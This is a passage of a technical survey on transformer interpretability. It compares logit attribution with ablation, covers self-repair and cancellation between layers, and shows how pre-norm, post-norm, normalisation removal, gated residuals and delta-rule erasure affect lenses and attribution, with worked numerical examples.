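McGrath and colleagues compared attribution with ablation in a much larger model, DeepMind's 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they computed every layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top token, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

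For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its attribution implied. This was unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers.

McGrath and colleagues found out why by computing the attribution again after each ablation. In their examples, removing one attention layer led a later attention layer to contribute much more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit in the normal run, and they lowered it less after the ablation, as one would expect if they erase part of what attention writes.

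At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit on the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later compensation, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs. In early layers, attention contributed more of it. Early layers also had the opposite mismatch, with almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because nearly all their influence on the output passes through later layers.

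Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, isn't necessary for models to learn to compensate, because the Chinchilla model learned to do so without it. An earlier explanation had attributed the compensation to dropout.

### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda extended the test from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

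Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it rarely compensated fully for the removed head, and it varied widely from token to token. For some heads, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. On some tokens, the logit rose when the researchers removed a head that had supported it. So one can't correct an attribution by subtracting a standard percentage for self-repair.

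Part of the repair involves no later layer at all. When S is the final divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the logit of a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and its removal makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

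Rushing and Nanda observed this in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation and on all of them when they replaced the head's output with zeros. A likely reason is that when a head contributes a lot, its output points the same way as many of the other vectors added to the sum, so removing it makes the sum shorter. Averaged over many layers, the change in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

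Neurons in the last MLP account for another part of the repair. If an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of tokens.

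It is still unclear why models self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it could be a side effect of iterative inference. If each layer reduces the error remaining in the current guess, removing an earlier head leaves more error for later heads to reduce. As counter-evidence, they mention that heads that copy from the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to undergo self-repair. The effect of the final scale also shows that some repair comes from the ablation itself and serves no purpose in the model.

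### Cancellation in ordinary runs

Ablation studies don't show how much later layers undo earlier ones in an unmodified network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the vectors that different layers write, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote vectors that were unrelated or reinforced each other. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and developed during pretraining.

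They also scaled a layer's write up and down in the input of the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion, so that layer does respond to the write. The response varied by direction. Among the fifty directions along which a write was largest, many had a response near −1, which cancels the change completely, and others had one near +0.5, which reinforces it. However, those fifty directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the write's variance.

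For two writes of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one, far less than the 90.7% removed in GELU-4L. Opposing writes can also come from a change of basis, as in the rotated network, where layer 1's contribution changed sign. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test logit attribution, so it isn't known how much of this cancellation lies along the directions of competing tokens. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so attributions in GPT-2 may not be typical of newer models.

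Oskin measured cancellation in the logits of 18 models, splitting them into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. The cancellation is milder in the two-layer example, where the contribution against the predicted token is −2 and the net lead is 0.5.

Because so many contributions cancel, the number of components "behind" a prediction depends heavily on which total they are compared with. One way to count them is to find the fewest terms that reach 90% of the total. In the two-layer example, layer 2 alone exceeds 90% of the net lead, but it takes layer 2 and the embedding to reach 90% of the positive contributions, and all three terms to reach 90% of all contributions regardless of sign. For a typical prediction in Oskin's 12-layer model, the corresponding counts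 were 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components.

Oskin argues for the smallest count, reasoning that most of the cancelling terms do general maintenance on the hidden state. But layer 2 supplies 300% of the net lead in the example, so a percentage of the net isn't a share in the usual sense. Ablation supports the small count better. Removing the 128 components with the highest contributions changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. The median number of components that had to be removed to change a prediction was 13.

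The ranking was less successful at finding components that could produce the answer by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that still gave the same token when every other component at that position was zeroed. The median size of these sets was eight, but the eight components with the highest contributions gave the same token for only 7% of predictions. Searches from two different starting points often found different sets, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common.

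The contributions also overstated how much removing components would lower the predicted token's logit. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered it by only 42–50% of their summed contributions, which is consistent with the earlier findings on self-repair.

### Two questions about the same write

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, defends attribution against such comparisons on the grounds that the linear split was never meant to agree with ablation. Attribution measures how much a write added to the score in the actual run, while patching and ablation measure how much the score would have changed if the write had been different. Attribution's measurement is exact when the final scale is frozen.

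Ablation also has weaknesses. Its result depends on what replaces the ablated output, and the replacement can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda also ask how to interpret a head with a large direct effect when later layers fully compensate for its ablation. The head's total effect is zero, even though it contributed directly to the prediction in the normal run.

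This defence applies to the arithmetic, but people often use attribution to decide which component was responsible for an answer, which is usually a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In GELU-4L, the first-layer head's contribution to "bottom" was exact, but it would have been nearly the same after almost any other text. Attribution can suggest which components to examine, but testing whether one was responsible requires an intervention.

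Computing the attribution before and after an ablation shows where the ablation's total effect came from, because, as McGrath and colleagues note, any change in the logits eventually arrives through some component's direct effect. In the version of the two-layer example where layer 2 responds, removing layer 1 takes away its −2, and layer 2's contribution falls from 1.5 to 1. The changes of +2 and −0.5 add up to the total effect of +1.5. Rushing and Nanda used the same method to divide self-repair among later heads, later MLPs and the final scale.

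### Readouts other than the unembedding

The derivation only requires a score that is linear in the final hidden state, so any fixed vector can take the place of u_A. It could be the weight vector of a linear probe, for example, or the output layer of a reward model. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences. Such a model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality:

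r = w_r · h_L + b_r

Nadaf's software library splits this number among attention and MLP sublayers by projecting each sublayer's output onto w_r. Because there is no rival token to subtract, the natural comparison is between the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt in the training data.

Nadaf applied the method to two reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs in every category tested. ArmoRM has no single w_r because it combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions.

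Patching ranked the sublayers very differently. For one pair of responses on helpfulness, Skywork's last three MLPs contributed the most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Across all 64 sublayers, the rank correlation between contribution size and patching effect size averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

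Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance in these models. However, the averages come from only three response pairs per model. The attribution also covers only writes at the last position, whereas the patching replaced a sublayer's output at every position in the text. Replacing the first MLP's output everywhere changes much of what the model receives about the response, so we should expect a large effect even if that MLP writes almost nothing along w_r.

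## Normalising the sum: pre-norm, post-norm and models without normalisation

A pre-norm transformer normalises the running sum only once, just before the unembedding, so direct logit attribution has to freeze only one scale for whole-layer writes. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum after every addition, which changed how much of each write reached the end. Other designs normalise each write before adding it. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to run without normalisation, which lets them measure how much error freezing the scale causes.

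### The two formulas

For a hidden state h with d coordinates, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) computes

LayerNorm(h) = G (h − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √(Σ_i (h_i − μ)² / d)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, the diagonal matrix G holds the learned gains, and β is the learned shift. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(h) = G h / r, where r = √(Σ_i h_i² / d)

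Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that only the division by σ or r has to remain a separate step, because the rest can be folded into neighbouring weights.

The other parts still affect what a layer receives. *VISIT* (2023) applied the logit lens before and after the first LayerNorm in a GPT-2 layer. Function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" gained. *VISIT* concludes that the normalisation brings new tokens to the top of the list, which a change of length alone could not do. A layer's input can therefore decode to different tokens from the hidden state it was copied from.

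### Before or after the addition

The two placements give different update rules:

pre-norm: h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(Norm(h_l))

post-norm: h_(l+1) = Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l))

In these formulas, F_l is a single sublayer without its normalisation. Each layer has two sublayers, so a 12-layer model takes 24 steps. Pre-norm passes h_l on unchanged, while post-norm rescales the whole sum so far and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

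Developers have mostly moved to pre-norm because it makes deep networks easier to train. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) adds that post-norm can still give slightly better final results with careful tuning. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020) compared both placements in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words and uses post-norm by default. At the same learning rate, post-norm scored 82.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and pre-norm scored 80.2. At ten times that rate, pre-norm reached 82.6, while post-norm training diverged.

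### How post-norm shrinks earlier writes

Suppose a post-norm model uses RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1, so that every normalised state has the same length. Suppose also that each write is as long as the state it joins and at right angles to it. Their sum is then √2 times as long as the state, and normalisation divides it by √2. Each step therefore multiplies the length of everything already in the state by 1/√2, and after ten steps 1/32 of the original length remains. Measured by squared length, the newest write then makes up half of the final state, the one before it a quarter, and the starting state less than a thousandth.

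In a pre-norm model, the final normalisation divides the embedding and every write by the same number, which keeps their relative sizes the same. For example, if the embedding and ten writes have the same length and are at right angles to one another, each supplies one eleventh of the squared length of the sum.

A trained post-norm model can slow the decay by writing shorter vectors. If each write is half as long as the state, each step shrinks earlier writes to 0.89 of their previous length, and about a third of their original length remains after ten steps. DeepNorm, a post-norm variant for very deep transformers, does something similar by multiplying the carried state by a constant above 1 before the addition.

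At the start of training, the sublayers' outputs dominate the sum in a post-norm model. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes research that traced the instability of post-norm training to this heavier dependence on the sublayers' outputs, which makes the network's output shift more.

The gains in post-norm can also change the basis, even when no layer writes anything. *BERT Busters* (2021) notes that each LayerNorm has its own learned gains. If one coordinate has a gain of 0.9 at each of ten steps and another has a gain of 1.1, the ratio of the second to the first grows by a factor of 7.4. A direction that combines the two coordinates therefore turns as the model carries it forward. This distortion can be read directly from the weights, unlike a rotation that training has built into the writes.

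### Attribution with a frozen scale at every step

Once we freeze all the scales, a post-norm network has exact carry maps. With RMSNorm, step l computes

h_(l+1) = M_l (h_l + u_l), where M_l = G_l / r_l

and r_l is the size of the sum before normalisation. A write u_l passes through its own step's M_l and then through all the later ones. With LayerNorm, M_l also subtracts the mean, and each learned shift is an extra term that later carry maps rescale.

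The two-layer example shows the difference. Suppose that each layer is one step, that the layers write the same vectors as before, and that all gains are 1. Rounded to two decimals, the contributions to A's lead are:

| Vector | No normalisation | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0) | +1 | +0.57 | +0.50 |
| Layer 1 (0, 2) | −2 | −1.13 | −0.99 |
| Layer 2 (1, −0.5) | +1.5 | +0.85 | +1.18 |
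| Total | +0.5 | +0.28 | +0.68 |

The pre-norm model divides all three vectors by 1.77. The post-norm model divides the embedding and layer 1's write by 1.58 and then by 1.27, but layer 2's write only by 1.27. Code written for pre-norm models would apply only the last divisor, 1.27, to all three vectors and report a total of 0.39 instead of 0.68.

Freezing is also a stronger assumption in a post-norm model. If we remove one write from a pre-norm model and hold the others fixed, the final divisor changes, but the remaining contributions keep their proportions. In the post-norm example, removing layer 1's write raises the embedding's contribution from 0.50 to 0.81 and lowers layer 2's from 1.18 to 0.86. These changes cancel almost exactly in the total here, but in general they won't.

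### Lenses on post-norm models

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the logit lens to a post-norm model. The adapted lens sets the later writes to zero, as the ordinary lens does, but keeps the later normalisations without their learned shifts. With no writes in between, each normalisation removes the scale left by the previous one, leaving the combined effect of the later gains and mean subtractions. The lens therefore corrects the distortion that the gains cause.

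It doesn't correct the decay, though, because it shows the intermediate state at full length even if the model carries only a small fraction of it to the end. If each write is as long as the state, the vector read ten steps before the end supplies 0.1% of the final state's squared length, so a confident reading can be a poor guide to the output.

This is less of a problem in principle for the tuned lens, because its translator can learn both the gains and the average of the later writes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, consider it unclear whether the layers of post-norm models gradually refine a prediction, which is the idea that motivated both lenses.

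Sandmann and colleagues tested their lens on the move-selecting network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a 15-layer post-norm transformer with DeepNorm scaling that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They decoded a move from every layer and had the layers play one another. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,117 after twelve layers and 2,268 after all fifteen. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%.

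The readings are thus meaningful, but the last three layers add more strength than the first twelve together. The middle layers' ranking of the moves also has almost no correlation with the final ranking. Both results would fit with late writes dominating the final state, but they could equally mean that the network does its hardest computation late. Training a pre-norm network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

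Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles where the lens gave the winning move at a middle layer but the full network chose a different one. In 63.4% of them, the lens still gave the winning move after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP alone changed the choice. Other tests supported the claim that the network had computed the winning line. Patching the squares of future moves changed the probability of the right move, and steering the network against its bias towards safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

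In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared reading BERT's hidden states directly with reading them through a fitted matrix. For each layer, they used regression to find the matrix that best maps its states to the final ones. The tuned lens instead learns to match the final prediction. They measured how often a layer's top token was among the model's own top one, five or ten. In the first ten layers of a 24-layer BERT, the unmapped states scored close to zero on all three measures, while the mapped states scored between 8% and 52%.

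Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether the top five tokens suited the sentence. Across all layers, 85.4% did with the fitted matrix and 52.8% did without it. A linear map can therefore recover a prediction despite large changes between BERT's layers.

The failure of the unmapped states is consistent with the algebra of post-norm, but it doesn't show that post-norm caused it. BERT also uses context on both sides of a hidden word, and every reading came from a position whose input was the same mask token. A fitted matrix helped the pre-norm GPT-2 too, by more than 20 percentage points on the top token up to layer 44 of 48. However, the unmapped states approximated later ones far worse in BERT than in GPT-2.

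### Normalising the write, or staying on a sphere

A third placement normalises a sublayer's output before adding it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + Norm(F_l(h_l))

OLMo 2 and recent Gemma models normalise the output of each sublayer before adding it to the shared vector. So does Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) write in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that Peri-LN is meant to balance the growth of the hidden state against the flow of gradients in large models.

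When a model normalises each layer's output before adding it to the shared vector, the running sum stays exact, because the normalised output is what the layer adds. The logit lens and layer-by-layer attribution therefore work unchanged. Splitting a layer's contribution among its heads requires freezing one more scale, because the heads share a divisor. Suppose two heads produce vectors of equal length at right angles. If we remove one, the divisor falls by a factor of √2 and the other head's contribution grows by 41%. In an ablation, this would look like compensation, although no later layer has responded.

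Output normalisation also fixes the approximate length of each layer's write. A pre-norm layer can write almost nothing on inputs that need no update, but a layer with a normalised output can't, because normalisation scales even a small output up to the usual length and the gains are the same for every input. The later writes that the logit lens leaves out will therefore always have substantial length, unless training makes the gains of late layers small.

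In nGPT, a variant of the GPT design, the hidden state always has length one, so each layer moves it along a sphere. If a step adds a vector at right angles to the state and rescales the result, turning the state by an angle θ, earlier writes are multiplied by cos θ. The post-norm example above corresponds to turns of 45 degrees, since cos 45° = 1/√2. Forty turns of 9 degrees would leave about 61% of an early write. How well the logit lens works therefore depends more on the size of the steps, and on whether they lead away from the starting direction, than on the sphere itself.

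### Training GPT-2 to do without normalisation

If we replace σ with a constant, normalisation becomes an affine map and the final logits become exactly linear in the writes. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small, using the average σ over a few texts as the constant, but replacing every σ at once damaged the model irreparably. Similarly, Yom Din and colleagues found that replacing layer normalisation with a linear map did more harm than replacing attention with one.

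Heimersheim succeeded in replacing the normalisations one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each replacement. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker temporarily needed a separate constant, because their states are much larger than those of other tokens. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy fine-tuned with normalisation intact. On the Pile, a broader collection, the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim roughly equates to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

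*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the one-at-a-time method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues instead fade out many normalisations together, by mixing each with a fixed rescaling and gradually shifting the weight to the latter. They also tested a version that removes only the internal normalisations and keeps the final one. The table gives the increase in loss on OpenWebText over models fine-tuned with normalisation:

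| GPT-2 size | All removed, one at a time | All removed, faded out together | Only internal ones removed, faded out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.056 | +0.046 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| Large | +0.014 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.051 | +0.035 |

The drop in performance is small, but the averages can hide rare failures. On the Pile, the XL model from the one-at-a-time method had a mean loss of 130, because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap to the models with normalisation.

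The final normalisation is harder to remove than the others because it stops training from lowering the loss by making the last hidden state longer. Doubling a state before it is normalised doesn't change the logits. Without the final normalisation, doubling the final state (2, 1.5) in the two-layer example raises A's probability from 62% to 73%, although the ratio of A's score to B's stays the same. Kanavalau and colleagues found that logits grew rapidly in small models trained without the final normalisation, and that a penalty for straying from a fixed length largely prevented the growth.

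### What happened to the tools

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the error of direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences. The researchers compared each head's contribution, calculated with the normalisation scale frozen, with its actual direct effect. They found the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final sum and normalising again. In the original model, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. It was 58% in the copy fine-tuned with normalisation and zero in the copy fine-tuned without it.

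The zero was guaranteed, since the two calculations are identical once the final scale is constant. The 49% is more informative because it shows that freezing the scale introduces a substantial error for single heads. But the test used only the logit of the correct token, and much of this error should cancel in a comparison between two tokens with similar logits. Removing normalisation also doesn't stop later layers from responding to an ablation.

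Some neurons, called confidence neurons, affect the output mainly through the scale of the final normalisation. They add long vectors that raise or lower all logits about equally, so direct logit attribution with a frozen scale attributes almost none of any token's lead to them. In an ordinary model, these vectors increase the number that the final normalisation divides by, which shrinks every lead and makes the model less confident. Holding the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activation increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident overall, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

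Attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the result of activation patching, was about as inaccurate without normalisation as with it across 480 prompts. Other nonlinear parts of the network must therefore cause most of the error, which researchers had often blamed on normalisation.

Heimersheim lists the final normalisation among the obstacles to using the logit lens, because it prevents a direction in the hidden state from having a fixed effect on the logits. If the scale is constant, it follows algebraically that the difference between two successive readings is exactly the contribution of the layer between them. Removing only the internal normalisations doesn't make these differences exact, because the final scale still varies with the input. Removing normalisation also can't fix the lens's failures on GPT-Neo or BLOOM, which have other causes.

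The fine-tuned models also differ from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's hidden state grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalisation, far above that of other tokens, but stays between roughly 300 and 500 without it. The share of attention heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token falls from 55% with normalisation to 45% without it. An attribution that is exact in the fine-tuned model may therefore describe a somewhat different computation from the original model's.

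## Gates and overwriting, across layers and across time

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a network computes from its current input and uses to scale something else. Normalisation divides the whole running sum by a single number, but a layer with a separate gate for each coordinate can keep one part of the hidden state and discard another. Gates that act from layer to layer change the arithmetic behind the lenses and direct logit attribution. Recurrent models such as Mamba instead apply gates from token to token. Their layers still add to a running sum, but also keep information in a memory that the lenses don't decode.

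### Gates on the carried state

Gated layers are a few months older than residual ones. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers that compute

h_(l+1) = C ⊙ h_l + T ⊙ H(h_l)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and H is the layer's usual nonlinear function. The transform gate T sets how much of H the layer writes, and the carry gate C sets how much of the old state it keeps. Srivastava and colleagues set C = 1 − T, so a layer with T near 0 passes its input through and a layer with T near 1 replaces it. In the carry-map formula, M is the diagonal matrix with the values of C on its diagonal, and the write is T ⊙ H.

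Suppose layer 2 of the two-layer example has both gates at 0.5 and computes H = (2, −1). Its write is still (1, −0.5), but it halves the state (1, 2) that it receives. The final state is (1.5, 0.5), and A leads by 1:

1.0 = 0.5 (embedding) − 1 (layer 1) + 1.5 (layer 2)

Attribution code written for plain addition would skip the halving and report 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. This kind of mistake is easy to catch because the contributions don't add up to the lead the model computed.

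The logit lens can go wrong without such a warning. Halving every coordinate doesn't change which token ranks first, but unequal gates can. If layer 2 carried 0.9 of the first coordinate and 0.1 of the second, the state (1, 2) would contribute (0.9, 0.2) to layer 2's output. The lens after layer 1 would show B ahead by 1, but A would lead by 0.7 in the part carried forward. Multiplying the state by the later layers' frozen carry gates corrects the reading. But those gates depend on the later layers' inputs, so the corrected reading for layer 1 also contains some of the later computation.

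The tuned lens can absorb gates that are the same on every input, because its translator can learn a fixed rescaling of each coordinate. If the gates vary, the translator has to settle for a compromise. The Jacobian lens also averages over inputs, but its derivative has an extra term. The derivative of C(h) ⊙ h is

diag(C) + diag(h) · ∂C/∂h

The first term is the frozen gate, and the second measures how the gate itself responds to a change in the state.

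Srivastava and colleagues trained 50-layer highway networks on small images, one set of handwritten digits and one of photographs in 100 classes. They found that the transform gates varied strongly from one image to another, with only a few open at a time. Most coordinates stayed constant over many layers, and most of the change happened in roughly the first 10 layers for the digits and the first 30 for the photographs. A frozen-gate attribution would still be exact for each image, but an average over images would not describe any single image very well.

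Even nearly closed transform gates can erase much of the original state over many layers. The digit network began training with a gate bias of −2, which by itself gives T = 0.12 and C = 0.88. After 49 such layers, 0.2% of the original state would remain. The photograph network began with a bias of −4, which would leave 41% after the same number of layers.

### Gated residuals in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

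Most language models replaced gates on the carried state with plain addition, but gates near the residual stream have returned in another form. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the open model of that name, released in August 2026, as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token. The Qwen team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), calls the residual design the Gated Residual.

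The Gated Residual keeps four parallel hidden vectors for each token, all starting as the token's embedding. A sublayer reads them through a gate with a separate value for each coordinate and adds its output F_l to vector i with a weight w_(l,i):

h^(i)_(l+1) = h^(i)_l + w_(l,i) F_l

The network computes these weights from the current state. Unlike the hyper-connections in the next section, the design has no operator that mixes the four vectors.

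The Gated Residual is closer to plain addition than to a highway network, because its read gates act on the copy that a sublayer receives, as normalisation does in a pre-norm transformer. No later layer shrinks what an earlier one wrote, and each of the four vectors is an exact sum of weighted writes. Attributing a logit requires freezing the write weights and any gates between the four vectors and the unembedding.

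Computing the read and write weights from the current state, instead of learning fixed weights, barely reduced the training loss but clearly improved benchmark results. The gate also made training more stable. At four times the best learning rate, the previous generation's design had frequent jumps in loss, while the new design had none.

### Erasing one direction

In a plain residual network, a layer can remove an earlier write only by adding its negative, as the erasing heads in GELU-4L do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, built erasure into the update rule. In its simplest version, each sublayer computes

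h_(l+1) = h_l + β (v − k · h_l) k

Here k is a vector of length one, and k · h_l measures how far the state extends in that direction. The update moves this amount towards a target v. With β = 0 nothing changes, with β = 1 the target replaces the old amount, and with β between 1 and 2 the update overshoots it. The output of the attention or MLP sublayer determines only the direction k, while two small added branches compute v and β.

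Rearranging the update shows its carry map:

h_(l+1) = (I − β k kᵀ) h_l + β v k

The matrix I − β k kᵀ multiplies a vector's component along k by 1 − β and leaves the component at right angles to k unchanged. An earlier write that lies partly along k therefore changes direction.

Suppose layer 2 of the example uses k = (−0.6, 0.8), β = 1 and v = 0.5. The state (1, 2) has a component of 1 along k. Erasing it leaves (1.6, 1.2), and writing the target adds (−0.3, 0.4), for a final state of (1.3, 1.6). Layer 1 wrote (0, 2), which favours B by 2, but the erasure changes that contribution to (0.96, 0.72), which favours A by 0.24.

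Both forms of the update give an exact attribution of A's lead:

| Vector | Erasure counted as carrying | Erasure counted as part of layer 2's write |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.16 | +1.00 |
| Layer 1 | +0.24 | −2.00 |
| Layer 2 | −0.70 | +0.70 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Layer 2's contribution has the same size in both columns but the opposite sign. The target it writes favours B by 0.7, but it also erases something that favoured B, so its overall change to the state favours A by 0.7. The left column is better for measuring what remains of each write, and the right column for measuring what each layer changed.

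In an ordinary transformer, separating erasure from new content takes an experiment like the one on GELU-4L. A delta-rule network computes k, v and β explicitly, so a single run is enough to separate the two. Splitting a layer's write among its attention heads is harder. The network rescales the sum of the heads' outputs to length one, so the attribution has to freeze the divisor they share. Each head also influences which direction the layer erases, and an attribution that freezes k omits that influence.

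Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 and 354 million parameters on 49 billion tokens. At the smaller size, the simplest version reached a loss of 2.848, compared with 2.854 for plain addition. A control with the same extra branches but no erasure did worse than plain addition, at 2.861, so the gain seems to come from the erasure. At the larger size, the simplest version reached 2.604, compared with 2.605 for plain addition. These differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. A version with four numbers for every coordinate of the state improved the loss more, to as low as 2.830 at the smaller size and 2.576 at the larger.

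How much this erasure would disturb the logit lens depends on which directions the layers erase. The smaller model has 24 sublayers and 768 coordinates. If every sublayer completely erased one random direction, an early write would keep about 97% of its squared length on average. But a layer that revises an earlier result has to erase along that result's direction, so the loss could be concentrated in the writes one wants to read. *Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) builds on the delta rule to remove redundant features that would otherwise accumulate in deep networks.

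A network can also keep the ordinary running sum and do its forgetting in a separate memory. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary residual stream x and adds a matrix M, in which each layer also stores its output under a key. The next layer receives x + Mq, where q is a query. Before storing an output, the network subtracts what M already returns for that key, and learned forgetting factors reduce the influence of older entries. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than a pre-norm transformer.

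The stream x remains an exact sum, so one can decode it or split it as usual. But a layer may have received information through M that cannot be read from x. If one freezes the keys, queries and forgetting factors, Mq is a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, so one can trace what a layer retrieved.

### What frozen gates hide

A component can affect the prediction by setting a gate, without writing anything towards a token. Suppose the example's hidden state has a third coordinate that neither token's unembedding vector uses, and that one head in layer 1 writes (0, 0, 1). Before adding its usual write, layer 2 halves the other two coordinates if the third is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0.

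A leads by 1 with the head in place and by 0.5 without it. The head is responsible for half of the lead, yet its direct logit attribution is zero because its write has no component along either token's vector. Confidence neurons work similarly through the final normalisation, but they scale all leads by the same factor, whereas a gate can act on a few coordinates and so change which token wins.

For a component that both writes towards a token and sets a gate, one can separate the two effects. If removing it changes a carried state from h to h′ and the gate from g to g′, then

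g′h′ − gh = g (h′ − h) + (g′ − g) h′

Frozen attribution accounts for only the first term. In the earlier example with a gate of 1/(1 + y), removing layer 1 while keeping layer 2's write fixed raises A's lead by 1.33. Half of that comes from losing layer 1's write, and half from the gate opening and letting the embedding through in full.

One can also apply attribution to the gate itself. A highway gate applies a sigmoid to a linear readout of the state, so one can project each write onto the gate's weight vector instead of the unembedding. In the three-coordinate example, this would identify the head that sets the gate. But the result is in units of the gate's input, so it doesn't measure how much the head changed A's lead.

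The Jacobian lens can pick up some of this influence, since its derivative includes the gate's response. But averaging over a large sample of texts may remove it, because the effects on any one token can cancel. For example, halving the old state reduces A's lead on texts where that state favours A, and B's lead on texts where it favours B.

How much we lose by freezing the coefficients depends on how much they vary between inputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured this in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model that computes new mixing matrices for every token. Replacing the matrices in the first 22 layers with the identity raised perplexity by 41%. Replacing each with its average over many texts raised perplexity by only 0.2% and lowered the average score on six benchmarks by 0.25 percentage points. The model relies on these matrices, but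 they behave almost like constants, so few components can be acting by changing them.

The coefficients could still matter on a few tokens without much changing an average over many tokens. The Qwen result is another reason for caution, because making the weights depend on the input had little effect on the loss but a clear effect on benchmarks. The two results don't conflict, because the test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash altered a model already trained with variable coefficients, whereas the Qwen team compared different designs.

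### Memory that passes from token to token

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, which becomes expensive for long texts. A recurrent model instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token. In Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, each coordinate x_t of a layer's processed input has its own short memory vector s_t:

s_t = a_t ⊙ s_(t−1) + b_t x_t

y_t = c_t · s_t + d x_t

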